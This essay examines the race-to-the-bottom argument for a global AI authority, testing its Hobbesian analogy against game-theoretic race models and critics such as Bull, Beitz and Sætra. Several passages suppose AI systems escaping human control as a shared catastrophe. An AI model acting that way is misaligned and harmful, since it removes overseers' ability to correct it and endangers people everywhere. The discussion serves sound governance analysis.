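# The race-to-the-bottom argument for international AI coordination and its Hobbesian analogy to the state

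## The argument, its premises and its basic terms

The race-to-the-bottom argument is a case for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally. According to the argument, countries that compete to develop AI will cut their safety and ethical standards to keep up with one another, and any country that stopped alone would fall behind, so only an authority above all of them could make them stop together. The argument is modeled on that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, who thought that people with no common power over them would attack one another until they set up a state. It replaces Hobbes's individuals with countries and his state with a global authority.

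A race to the bottom is a process in which rivals lower their standards in response to one another until all of them have lower standards than they would choose together. The term does not cover standards that fall for an unrelated reason, such as a change of government, or low standards that every rival is content with.

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, gave the argument its Hobbesian form in a few sentences. The argument is that without global governance, nations would compete with no regard for ethics, safety or accountability. Some countries and their citizens would benefit from the technology while others suffered injustice, displacement and insecurity, and power might concentrate to the point of totalitarianism. An authority that reined in the nation states could prevent this. Coeckelbergh hedges all of it ("Some might add", "one could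 argue"), and he thinks his own case for global governance, which rests on a moral duty to deal with harms that cross borders, does not need it. He reports the Hobbesian argument more than he defends it, so refuting it would not affect most of his article.

The claim about racing has more committed recent defenders. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn the United States against trying to be first to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The country might lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of systems far more intelligent than their makers. They expect such a race to weaken both safety practices and their regulation. They write that regulation can sometimes check races of this kind, but that this is hard beyond the borders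 of a sovereign state, which is close to Hobbes's thought about people without a ruler. Yet they stop well short of supporting a global authority. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities), and they think proposals for an international agency or monopoly face some of the same obstacles as the old plans for controlling atomic energy. They put more hope in safety research, which can help every country even if only one does it.

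### Six premises

A reader can evidently accept much of the argument about racing and still reject the remedy. Listing the premises the full argument needs helps show which ones such a reader could reject.

1. States compete over AI. Budgets, strategy papers, export controls and official speeches bear on this. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions, which is odd conduct for a government bent on winning.
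2. Competition lowers standards. Formal models can show when it would. Experiments, statistical studies of competition in other fields, and the record of AI companies and governments can show whether it does.
3. The harm crosses borders. This depends on how AI systems fail and how people misuse them, so incident records and technical research are the places to look. A biased hiring system mostly harms people where the employer uses it; a system beyond anyone's control could harm people anywhere.
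4. States cannot restrain themselves by agreement. The history of arms control is the main test, along with experiments on whether people cooperate when nobody rules them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute.
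5. A global authority could restrain them. History is again the best guide, though a thin one. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, but Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that the great powers have never submitted to anything as invasive.
6. The dangers of such an authority are smaller than those of the race. Nobody has observed either at full scale, so political theory has to carry much of the weight here, helped by what history shows about concentrated power.

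The claim about agreements is in tension with the claim about an authority, because states that could not agree on anything could not agree to set up an authority either. The first claim must therefore be the narrower one that states can make agreements but cannot count on one another to keep them when nobody enforces them. Coeckelbergh's moral case avoids this difficulty because it depends on little more than harm that crosses borders and a duty to address it.

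### Corner-cutting and rule-cutting

The claim that competition lowers standards covers two different processes. In corner-cutting, developers, or the states behind them, skip safety work to save time and finish before their rivals. A laboratory might shorten its tests or release a system before it understands how the system behaves. In rule-cutting, governments weaken or delay rules in the hope of keeping or attracting investment in AI development.

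A race among developers to cut corners and a race among governments to regulate less need separate evidence. A company may halve its testing period without any legislature loosening its rules, and when a parliament postpones an AI law, laboratories may keep up their own standards for fear of lawsuits or lost customers. Corner-cutting also does not always call for an international remedy. If two firms in San Francisco are cutting corners to beat each other, the United States could stop both with a domestic law. The Hobbesian argument requires either that developers in different countries are driving each other's standards down or that fear of foreign rivals keeps governments from passing the domestic law.

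The second possibility combines the two processes. Rendall and colleagues report that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. This suggests rule-cutting, but a government may cite a rival to support a policy it wanted anyway. To establish rule-cutting, one would have to show that the government would have kept the rule if the rival had kept its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider national standards promising for the use of AI, but less viable where there is a race to the bottom in its development. *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* likewise treats the race to the bottom as a reason for worldwide safety standards in AI research, and as the problem least likely to be solved.

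### Externalities, and two games

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose that skipping a round of tests gains a country 3 units of advantage but creates an expected harm of 10, of which 2 fall at home and 8 abroad. The country has a net gain of 1, while the world as a whole has a net loss of 7. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, counts the safety lost in a high-stakes race among the negative externalities of competition. He extends the point to anything people value that slows a competitor down, including privacy and equality. He thinks global institutions could govern such effects in principle, but that great-power rivalry makes this especially hard.

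The country in the example did not need a rival to behave badly, so externalities alone give countries a reason to coordinate. In a race, what each country does also depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers two simple models of a race. In each, two states choose whether to develop AI safely or unsafely. Higher numbers are better, and each cell gives a state's own payoff first and the other state's second.

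The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | Other state safe | Other state unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Own choice: safe** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Own choice: unsafe** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival develops AI safely, a state gets a payoff of 4 from unsafe development and 3 from safe development. If its rival develops AI unsafely, the payoffs are 2 and 1. Each state therefore chooses unsafe development whatever it expects its rival to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 by developing AI safely.

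In the assurance game two of the numbers change places:

| | Other state safe | Other state unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Own choice: safe** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Own choice: unsafe** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each state now does best by matching its rival, developing AI safely if the rival does and unsafely if it does not. There are therefore two stable outcomes, and both states prefer the one in which both develop safely. Mutual suspicion may still lead them to the other.

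The difference between the two games determines what kind of institution states need. Let *p* be the probability that a state gives to the other's staying safe. In the prisoner's dilemma, safety earns it 1 + 2*p* on average and unsafe development earns 2 + 2*p*. Unsafe development therefore earns 1 more however much the state trusts the other. An enforcer can make safety the better choice in every case by taking more than 1 from any state that develops AI unsafely. If inspectors catch only half the offenders, the penalty has to exceed 2. In the assurance game, safety earns 1 + 3*p* and unsafe development earns 2 + *p*, so safety is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. Each state then needs only enough confidence in the other, which verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, can supply without any penalty.

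The required confidence also falls as the payoff for joint safety grows. If that payoff rises from 4 to 10, a state needs to think there is only a one-in-eight chance that the other will cooperate. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, rely on this to argue that verification of a treaty on superintelligence could work even if it were far from perfect.

A shared disaster is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If one reckless developer is enough to cause the disaster, and it hurts both states equally, we can represent it by subtracting 2 from both states' payoffs in every cell where at least one of them is unsafe. Joint safety still gives 3 each, but a lone racer now gets 2, its careful rival gets −1, and two racers get 0 each. A state then does better by being safe if its rival is safe and by racing if its rival races, which makes this an assurance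 game. Any shared loss above 1 has the same effect. Which table describes AI therefore depends on how much states fear a common catastrophe compared with how much they fear each other.

Katzke and Futerman think the common danger dominates, at least for superintelligence. If the technology is powerful enough to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, they reason, then a race towards it could start a war, and a system that escaped control would threaten the state that built it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same kind of payoff table, with 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite result. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a weighted measure of its rival's, and safety work slows capability down, so each side cuts that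 work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for disaster, and leaving disaster out more or less produces a prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers have not settled whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the security dilemma for an assurance game, while *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites it for a situation in which each side does better by arming, whatever the other does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. The answer may also change over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only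 restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either can last. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might carry over to the United States and China.

The weak point of the hopeful reading is that leaders act on the risk they perceive. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, with the perceived cost of losing control as the key variable. They find that a race is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level. They also find cases in which the leading state prefers to pause and the lagging state prefers to race, which neither symmetrical table can represent.

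Rivals might even prefer racing each other to both acting safely. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both act unsafely earn 2 each per round, and two who both act safely earn 1 each. Only the risk of losing everything, which builds up with unsafe play, can make joint unsafe play worse than joint safety. Before accounting for that risk, joint safety is worth 59 over the whole game and joint unsafe play 68, so there is a dilemma only if the risk exceeds about 13 per cent. Below that level, two unsafe players get the outcome they would have chosen together, so it is not a race to the bottom.

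### Three conclusions

People use the race-to-the-bottom argument to support conclusions of different strengths. The most modest is that states should coordinate through common rules, agreements, shared research and perhaps mutual inspection. These are all forms of global governance, which in the broad sense means any arrangement that coordinates states, whether or not it can compel them. A stronger conclusion is that there should be a global authority, an international body that can make binding decisions on AI and enforce them against states. The strongest is that there should be a world government, a single political authority over all states. A global AI authority would be a limited version of this.

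The same measure can count as either coordination or authority. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe intrusive monitoring of AI development in every country, and name it differently depending on whether states or an international body enforce it. Coeckelbergh makes a larger shift without comment, ending one paragraph with a global authority that restrains nation states and considering in the next how bleak things would be without world government. Later in the article he distinguishes the two, and lists councils and international agreements as other forms of global governance.

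If the AI race is an assurance game, coordination is enough, and the claim that states cannot restrain themselves by agreement is false. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, something has to change the payoffs, but a global authority is not the only way to do that. States can punish each other with trade sanctions or by withdrawing their own restraint in later rounds. The case for an authority therefore depends on the race being a prisoner's dilemma and on a reason to think that mutual punishment would fail.

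World government requires more than a global authority does, though the difference may be smaller than it seems. A body able to compel the United States or China against its will would need more force than either has, which would bring it close to governing the world. A body that relied on their consent would avoid this, but it would also be far from Hobbes's sovereign, the ruler to whom everyone gives up the right to judge and enforce.

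## Hobbes's case for the state and whether it extends to countries

Treating countries like Hobbes's individuals is an example of the domestic analogy, the inference that states need a common power to live in peace because individuals do. Hobbes never drew that inference. He wrote *Leviathan* (1651) largely to explain how a country can avoid civil war, and he gave the relations between countries only a few short passages. Forsyth, in *Thomas Hobbes and the external relations of states*, observes that political theorists have seen those relations as on the fringe of Hobbes's theory. Students of international relations, however, use Hobbes's name as shorthand for realism, the view that states compete for power because nobody rules over them. For AI, the analogy depends on whether rival countries meet the assumptions behind each step of Hobbes's argument.

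### From equality to the sovereign

Hobbes starts from rough equality. In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, he grants that people differ in strength and wit, but argues that nobody is strong enough to be safe, because the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Since people are about equally able, they are about equally hopeful of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot share, they become enemies.

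Countries competing over AI are only partly equal. The United States and China may each be able to threaten the other, but most countries could not threaten either of them with AI of their own. Many people who worry about a race also fear that somebody might win permanently, a possibility that Hobbes's account does not include. His account fits AI competition better in chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, where he remarks that people without a government learn who is stronger only by fighting. Governments cannot easily see how good a rival's secret systems are, and a government that overestimates them has as much reason to hurry as it would if its estimate were correct.

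Hobbes argues that equality leads to quarrels through competition, diffidence (distrust) and glory. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation, over things as small as "a word, a smile, a different opinion". In AI the counterparts are commercial and military advantage, the fear that a rival will get there first, and national prestige. Diffidence matters most for the race argument because it can make people fight when they would rather be left alone. Hobbes thinks the most reasonable way to be safe is to overpower others before they become dangerous. Because some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires, those who would be content with what they have cannot last long if they only defend themselves.

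In the assurance game, even a few such people can make restraint much harder to sustain. With the payoffs given earlier, a state does better to develop AI safely only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If it sees a 30 per cent chance that the rival's leaders want supremacy for its own sake and will race whatever happens, it must be more than 71 per cent confident that leaders without that ambition would hold back. If it puts that chance at 50 per cent, even certainty that other leaders would hold back is not enough. Two states that both prefer restraint may therefore race because neither can tell what the other prefers.

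The analogy is weaker when it comes to motive. Hobbes's people harm one another on purpose, whereas a developer that skips safety tests is not attacking anyone and may well be among the victims if the system fails. Much of what an AI authority would have to prevent is this kind of carelessness, which is not one of Hobbes's causes of quarrel.

Hobbes's idea of war also covers much more than a race to the bottom. He compares war to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. People are at war for as long as they are known to be ready to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. By this definition, countries with no ruler over them are at war even in years without fighting. A race to the bottom requires standards to fall, so one could accept that countries are in a state of nature and still doubt that they are in such a race.

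Hobbes argues in chapter 14 of *Leviathan* that it is rational for people to give up their claim to everything if others will too, but that they cannot rely on one another's promises to do so. If both sides promise to act later, any reasonable suspicion makes the agreement void. Whoever acts first has no assurance that the other will follow, because "the bonds of words are too weak" to hold back ambition and greed. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training their largest models for a year, and the United States stops first. If China carries on, it gains a year on the United States. The United States could safely stop first if a higher power could punish China for breaking the agreement.

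This step fits AI best, though there are ways around it. The two countries could pause for a month at a time, each renewing the pause only if the other had complied, so neither would risk more than a month's lead. This would not help if a month were enough to gain a decisive advantage. Hobbes adds that the suspicion must come from something that happens after the agreement, because a worry that did not stop someone from promising cannot excuse him from keeping the promise. By his reasoning, inspectors who prevented new suspicions from arising would help keep the agreement in force.

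Hobbes thinks that breaking a covenant can be unreasonable even where there is no ruler. In *Of Other Laws of Nature* he imagines a "fool" who holds that people may break their covenants whenever it benefits them, especially when the gain would let them ignore everyone else's power. A government that breaks an AI agreement to gain a decisive lead takes nearly the same position. Hobbes replies that nobody survives the state of nature without allies, and that nobody would knowingly accept an ally who thinks cheating is reasonable. He adds that a cheat who prospers does so because other people make mistakes, which he could not reasonably count on.

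Hobbes's reply is weaker when applied to great powers. His outcast dies, but the United States or China could lose many of its allies and survive. A small country that buys all its advanced chips abroad is more like the outcast. Hobbes also limits the reply to cases in which the other side has already kept its promise or some power can force the cheat to keep his, so it does not cover promises that neither side has yet kept and no one can enforce.

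Hobbes argues in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that people need a ruler to enforce their agreements, because "Covenants, without the sword, are but words". An alliance against a common enemy is not enough, because it falls apart once the enemy is gone or the allies disagree about who the enemy is. Each person must agree with every other to hand the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. In chapter 18, Hobbes explains that the subjects contract only with one another, so the ruler cannot break the contract and they cannot depose him for breaking it.

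Hobbes's argument is harder to extend to states because there are so few of them. If a million equally strong people create a sovereign and one rebels, the sovereign still has the strength of 999,999 against one, but with two equally strong states it would have only the strength of one against one. Smaller countries would add some strength, but in AI much of it lies with two countries, so an authority over them would depend on the forces it was meant to restrain.

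Hobbes also insists that the sovereign's powers are indivisible. The sovereign commands the army, raises taxes, decides on war and peace, makes the rules of property, judges disputes, appoints officials, punishes offenders and controls which doctrines people may teach. Hobbes thinks each of these powers depends on the others. A ruler who gives away the army cannot enforce his courts' judgments, and one who gives away the power to tax cannot pay the army. He blames the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared these powers.

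### The kings and their subjects' industry

In chapter 13, Hobbes answers readers who might doubt that anyone had ever lived in such a condition. He says that some peoples in America did, and that even if no individuals ever had, kings always have. They face one another "in the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their borders and spies in their neighbors' countries. This comparison strongly supports the domestic analogy, but Hobbes withdraws most of that support in the next sentence. He writes that because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", the misery that individuals suffer without a ruler does not follow.

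Industry here means productive work in general, and it comes first in Hobbes's list of what people in the state of nature lack. Since they cannot be sure of keeping what they make, they do not farm, sail, build or study, and their lives are "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short". Hobbes argues that people should accept a ruler with unlimited power to escape that misery. Countries have no common power over them either, but if their people can still work productively, countries have no comparable reason to give up their independence. The passage is therefore the main obstacle in the text to the Hobbesian argument for a global AI authority. Hobbes considers the comparison between people and countries on which that argument depends and agrees that kings are in a state of war, but he denies that this causes the misery that would justify a sovereign over them.

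Hobbes's word "thereby" further weakens the analogy, because it means that kings protect their subjects' work by means of their forts and garrisons. A government could defend an AI race in the same way, by arguing that building powerful systems quickly keeps its people safe and prosperous.

Hobbes also says in chapter 17 that kingdoms, which he calls "greater families", try to weaken their neighbors because they have no other security, and that they do so justly. In chapter 22 he calls leagues between commonwealths lawful, and "profitable for the time they last", even though no human power rules over their members. He evidently leaves room for treaties without a world sovereign.

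The best textual support for extending Hobbes's argument to countries is the end of chapter 30 of Leviathan, where he says that the law of nations and the law of nature are the same. The law of nature requires individuals to seek peace, so perhaps it also requires kings to set up a common ruler. But Hobbes adds that a sovereign has the same right to secure his people as a man has to secure his own body, and that only conscience can judge how he uses it. The law of nature requires people to give up their rights only as far as they themselves think necessary for peace and their own defense, and a king whose subjects are working in safety may well think a common ruler unnecessary.

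Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, offers an explanation of why Hobbes found war between states more bearable than war between individuals. Equality makes individuals dangerous to one another because any of them can kill any other. Rough equality makes states less dangerous to one another, since an attacker with no clear advantage can expect heavy losses. Jaede cites a late dialogue in which Hobbes says that mutual fear may keep nations quiet for a time, but that they will invade "upon every visible advantage". A state's people may also survive its defeat by submitting to the conqueror, who has good reason to protect his new subjects.

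Jaede's explanation concerns war and does not apply neatly to AI. Two evenly matched countries might be afraid to attack each other yet race harder because each could still overtake the other, which is close to what Roussel and colleagues found in their model. And if AI gave one side a visible advantage, the balance Jaede describes would disappear.

### Bull and Beitz against the domestic analogy

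The domestic analogy, as defined by the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, holds that order among states depends on the same conditions as order within them, so achieving it would require reproducing the institutions of domestic society worldwide. *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) quotes Bull's definition, which is the standard one, in full.

Bull rejected the analogy between people and states, partly because he thought that trying to understand something through analogies with something else was "a sign of infancy in a subject". That is a little harsh, since an analogy can suggest a hypothesis to test, but it is fair to those who use an analogy in place of evidence. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (Sætra, 2022) reports that Bull also thought states are less vulnerable to sudden and violent death than people are, and that they already form an "international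 society", with shared rules and institutions that keep some order among them without a government. If Bull is right, states can have order without a common power over them, and an AI treaty could build on the rules and institutions they already share.

In 1979, the political philosopher Charles Beitz gave four reasons why states are unlike individuals in the state of nature. Sætra answers each.

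Beitz's first reason is that Hobbes's individuals are isolated, while states form coalitions. Sætra replies that Hobbes's state of nature is full of groups. The weak kill the strong "by confederacy", invaders arrive with "forces united", and the peoples of America live under the government of families, which for Hobbes can be large enough to count as small political communities. Hobbes's text supports Sætra, since Hobbes also describes kingdoms as greater families.

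Beitz also argues that states are far less equal in power than individuals, so the strongest have little to fear. Sætra thinks technology has changed this. Nuclear weapons can destroy a whole state suddenly, and digital technology lets foreign powers undermine one from a distance. He adds that the people who make a state's decisions are individuals, whom an assassin can kill like anyone else. The point about nuclear weapons is strong, but the one about assassins is weaker because a state can lose its leader while its subjects go on working as before.

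The third difference Beitz sees is that individuals in the state of nature, unlike countries, do not depend on one another at all. Sætra thinks his own account of families and alliances already answers this. That account does show that Hobbes's individuals need other people, but it doesn't settle whether countries that trade heavily with each other have reasons to cooperate that Hobbes's scattered families lacked. This question is the part of the comparison that matters for AI.

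Beitz's last reason is that states, unlike individuals in the state of nature, have some means of enforcing agreements. Sætra answers that covenants in the state of nature are possible but precarious. Hobbes holds that a man who promises a ransom to save his life must pay it, and that a weaker prince who makes a bad peace out of fear must keep it unless some new cause for fear arises. Fear of God and pride in keeping one's word can also make promises more reliable. Sætra finds agreements among states today similarly possible but precarious, since states sign treaties and sometimes keep them, but still go to war and let the climate deteriorate.

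Together, the replies make the state of nature look much more like international relations. Sætra argues that Hobbes exaggerated its horrors for effect. He cites the Hobbes scholar Kinch Hoekstra, who showed that Hobbes's list of the arts and comforts missing from the state of nature follows an old rhetorical pattern. He also notes that Hobbes's earlier books describe it more mildly.

The milder Sætra makes the state of nature, the better it matches the world of states, but the less reason it gives anyone to accept a sovereign. Hobbes defends unlimited power by comparing it with the alternative. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, he admits that subjects may suffer under a ruler's passions, but replies that the worst they could suffer under any government is hardly noticeable beside the miseries of civil war or of life without a ruler. The comparison is much closer if life without a ruler includes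 families, alliances, some industry and promises that people often keep. Covenants that are possible but precarious may need only more assurance, which verification could provide.

### Sætra's argument from individuals

Sætra's second argument for world government does not depend on states resembling people. Hobbes built his theory on individuals and valued peace because it spares them violent death. Sætra argues that anyone who follows Hobbes should therefore value states only as a means of protecting the people in them. Hobbes defended the state because it was the means of peace available in his time. On this view, any political arrangement should be judged only by how well it keeps the peace.

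Hobbes offers good support for this, since he thought that subjects owe obedience to a ruler only while he can protect them. If a conqueror takes over their protection, they may obey the conqueror. As Bull noticed, Hobbes gives nobody a reason to prefer their own sovereign to a foreign one. Sætra compares today's states to the private security firms that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined as a stage on the way to government. As evidence that states are failing to protect people, he cites Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the environmental crisis. Sætra differs here from Immanuel Kant, who wanted a federation that left its member states sovereign.

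The argument from individuals is the better of the two. Beitz's objections do not apply to it, and it makes the passage about the gladiators a claim that can be tested against evidence. Hobbes excused kings because their subjects could work in safety. If states can no longer provide that safety, the excuse no longer holds, whatever Hobbes believed in 1651. Sætra observes that others, including Coeckelbergh in a 2021 book, had proposed similar arguments without examining in much detail how well the state of nature transfers to international relations.

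Sætra admits that the failings of states don't prove a world government would do better, and he names three limits to the argument. First, a government of the whole world might be too large to be stable, as Kant thought. Second, the transition could be worse than keeping the current system, because states are unlikely to agree to it and conquest could be catastrophic in a world with nuclear weapons. A gradual transfer of power to a body like the United Nations would be safer, but he grants that realists have reason to think it unlikely. Third, a government on Hobbes's model might be neither liberal nor democratic. He concludes only that people should look for workable paths to a world government and take one if it opens.

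A world government would abolish war between states by definition, but people could still fight over who controlled it. That would be a civil war, which Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* to prevent. To compare a world state with a system of separate states, one would have to know how often the world state would break down and how many people would die when it did, and nobody has data on either.

### Whether AI supplies the missing misery

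Hobbes's exception for states would no longer hold if AI created a danger from which states could not protect their subjects. A system that escaped human control and could act anywhere would be such a danger, and an epidemic engineered with the help of AI might be another. Border defenses would not keep out either one, so subjects and their work would be as insecure as their rulers.

Jaede notes that David Gauthier and Howard Warrender, two leading interpreters of Hobbes, asked during the Cold War whether the spread of nuclear weapons might make states as equally vulnerable to one another as individuals are. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann argued that a Hobbesian state that led its people into a war of extermination would release them from their duty to obey. Hobbes's consolation that the defeated can submit to the victor fails in such a war, and it fails even more clearly in an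 AI catastrophe that leaves no human victor.

AI might be worse than nuclear weapons in one respect, because the threat of retaliation can deter a government from firing its missiles but can't prevent an accident. If the danger is that a developer in a hurry loses control of a system, the armed standoff that Hobbes found tolerable between kings gives no protection, and it may make developers hurry more.

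However, if the shared catastrophe is large enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each country prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. The risk of an AI catastrophe would therefore bring back the misery Hobbes described, but it also weakens the case for a sovereign to end it.

A Hobbesian would reply that this assumes countries agree about the danger. In the state of nature, Hobbes says, people are "judges of the justness of their own fears". He argues that ants and bees live together without a ruler partly because none of them thinks it could run things better. People do think so, and they quarrel over how to use their common strength even when they want the same thing. If one government expects powerful AI to end in disaster and another expects prosperity, better verification will not settle the matter, because each can see what the other is doing and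 still disagree about what it will lead to. Simple payoff tables leave out this disagreement, since both sides in them already know what is at stake. Hobbes's sovereign makes one judgment for everyone, and I think this is the most useful thing his theory adds to the debate about AI.

Most of what people mean by falling standards is nowhere near that level. Shorter testing periods, weaker privacy rules, biased hiring systems and delayed laws can do real harm, but people go on working, trading and keeping what they earn. Hobbes does expect the state to secure more than survival. At the start of chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, he says that the safety of the people is not "a bare preservation" but includes the other comforts they gain by lawful work. If AI destroyed livelihoods on a large scale, it would literally damage their industry. But Hobbes makes protecting these comforts a duty of each country's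 own sovereign, who can tax, regulate and provide for those who lose their work. The loss of livelihoods would be a reason for an authority over sovereigns only if competition from abroad made these remedies impossible, and that claim about rule-cutting needs its own evidence.

Hobbes could not have accepted Coeckelbergh's worry about totalitarianism as an objection to concentrated power, because he thought such power was the solution. He held that a sovereign may act wickedly but cannot treat his subjects unjustly, because they have authorized everything he does.

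### What a Hobbesian AI authority would be

If AI put countries in the position of Hobbes's individuals, as the analogy claims, they would need a sovereign with all the powers listed in chapter 18 of *Leviathan*. It would command forces stronger than those of any member, including the United States and China, and tax the members to pay for them. It would decide who may own advanced chips and models, judge every dispute about them, and choose which research people may publish. No country could leave. A country that voted against the arrangement would have to obey with the rest or remain in the state of war, where the others could destroy it "without injustice". Because the sovereign promises nothing to its subjects, they would have no lawful complaint if it used AI against them.

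An inspection agency has almost none of this. It may visit laboratories, count chips and report what it finds, but it has no army, and the countries it inspects can expel its staff. In Hobbes's terms, the treaty behind it is a league, valid as long as there is no just cause of distrust. Hobbes himself says that leagues may be worth having, but supporting them does not require his argument for the state, which is meant to show that agreements of this kind are not enough.

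The Hobbesian analogy supports a sovereign with more power than advocates of a limited AI agency want, and it doesn't give enough reason to prefer a limited agency to no agreement at all. Hobbes would say that a sovereign over AI alone cannot exist, because whoever has enough force to overrule a great power on AI is sovereign in everything else too.

Hobbes may be wrong that peace requires an undivided sovereign. Many countries divide power between legislatures, courts and regions without falling into civil war. But a defender of the analogy cannot easily use their example, because it suggests that states too might avoid misery through partial and overlapping arrangements, without an undivided sovereign above them.

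A country's leaders could also cite Hobbes in favor of racing. Hobbes held that a sovereign could gain power by agreement or by force, as when a conqueror spares his enemies on condition that they obey. Sætra quotes Bull's observation that Hobbes's theory gives us no good reason to resist a world government that comes about by conquest. By this reasoning, a country that won the AI race and used its lead to impose order on everyone else would have as good a claim to be sovereign as any body that the nations set up together.

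## Formal models of AI races

Hobbes derived a war from assumptions about what people want and how much they know about one another. Formal models of AI races use the same approach, but with numbers. The modeler specifies what each racer can choose and what each outcome is worth to it, then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no racer would gain by changing its own choice alone. Such a model can show which assumptions produce a race to the bottom, but not whether one is happening, because a modeler can always produce a race by choosing suitable payoffs. Nor can it show whether people would behave as it predicts, which experiments like the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can test.

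### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model, which later modelers still cite, of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

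A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*, the rival can overtake a leader that chooses safety *s* only by going below *s* − *d*. On average, the rival gets *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win and just under *s* − *d* if it undercuts as little as possible, so it does better by undercutting once *s* exceeds *d*/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing the race, so it chooses exactly *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

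With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and get a payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 for losing. When the leader chooses 0.4, the rival gets at most 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to undercut the leader. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. If neither team has a lead and there is any enmity between them, neither takes any precautions.

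With moderate enmity (0.5), the teams are in a race to the bottom, because complete safety would give the leader 1 instead of 0.4 and the rival 0.5 instead of 0.2. With enmity at 1, the rival gets 0 whether the leader is careful or reckless, so it would gain nothing from an agreement that left it in second place. Bitter enemies would therefore have to agree before they knew which was ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose there are two teams with enmity of 1, and their capabilities vary at random between 0 and 2. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own, their formulas give a 33 per cent chance of disaster, and if everyone knows everything, 42 per cent. A team in the dark gains only a little in its chance of winning by cutting a little safety. A leader that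 can see a rival close behind knows that it must cut safety or lose. (When both enmity and the spread of capabilities are low, full knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, but ignorance is never worse than either.)

This result complicates verification, because an inspector who counts chips to check a treaty also shows each government how close the race is. But the teams in this model choose once and can't respond to what they later see, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. The result is therefore weak evidence about rivals who can watch each other and adjust.

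Extra teams usually add to the danger. When teams know one another's capabilities, enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and they rarely win against a larger field.

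### Where rules help and where they do harm

Armstrong and colleagues leave out regulators. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, add a simple form of regulation and ask when it would leave developers better off. Their race lasts many rounds, with a modest benefit in each and a large prize for finishing first. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff each round and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one keeps that payoff and moves faster, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Others may also find it out in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Developers copy whoever is doing better rather than calculating an equilibrium, and Han and colleagues work out which behavior spreads.

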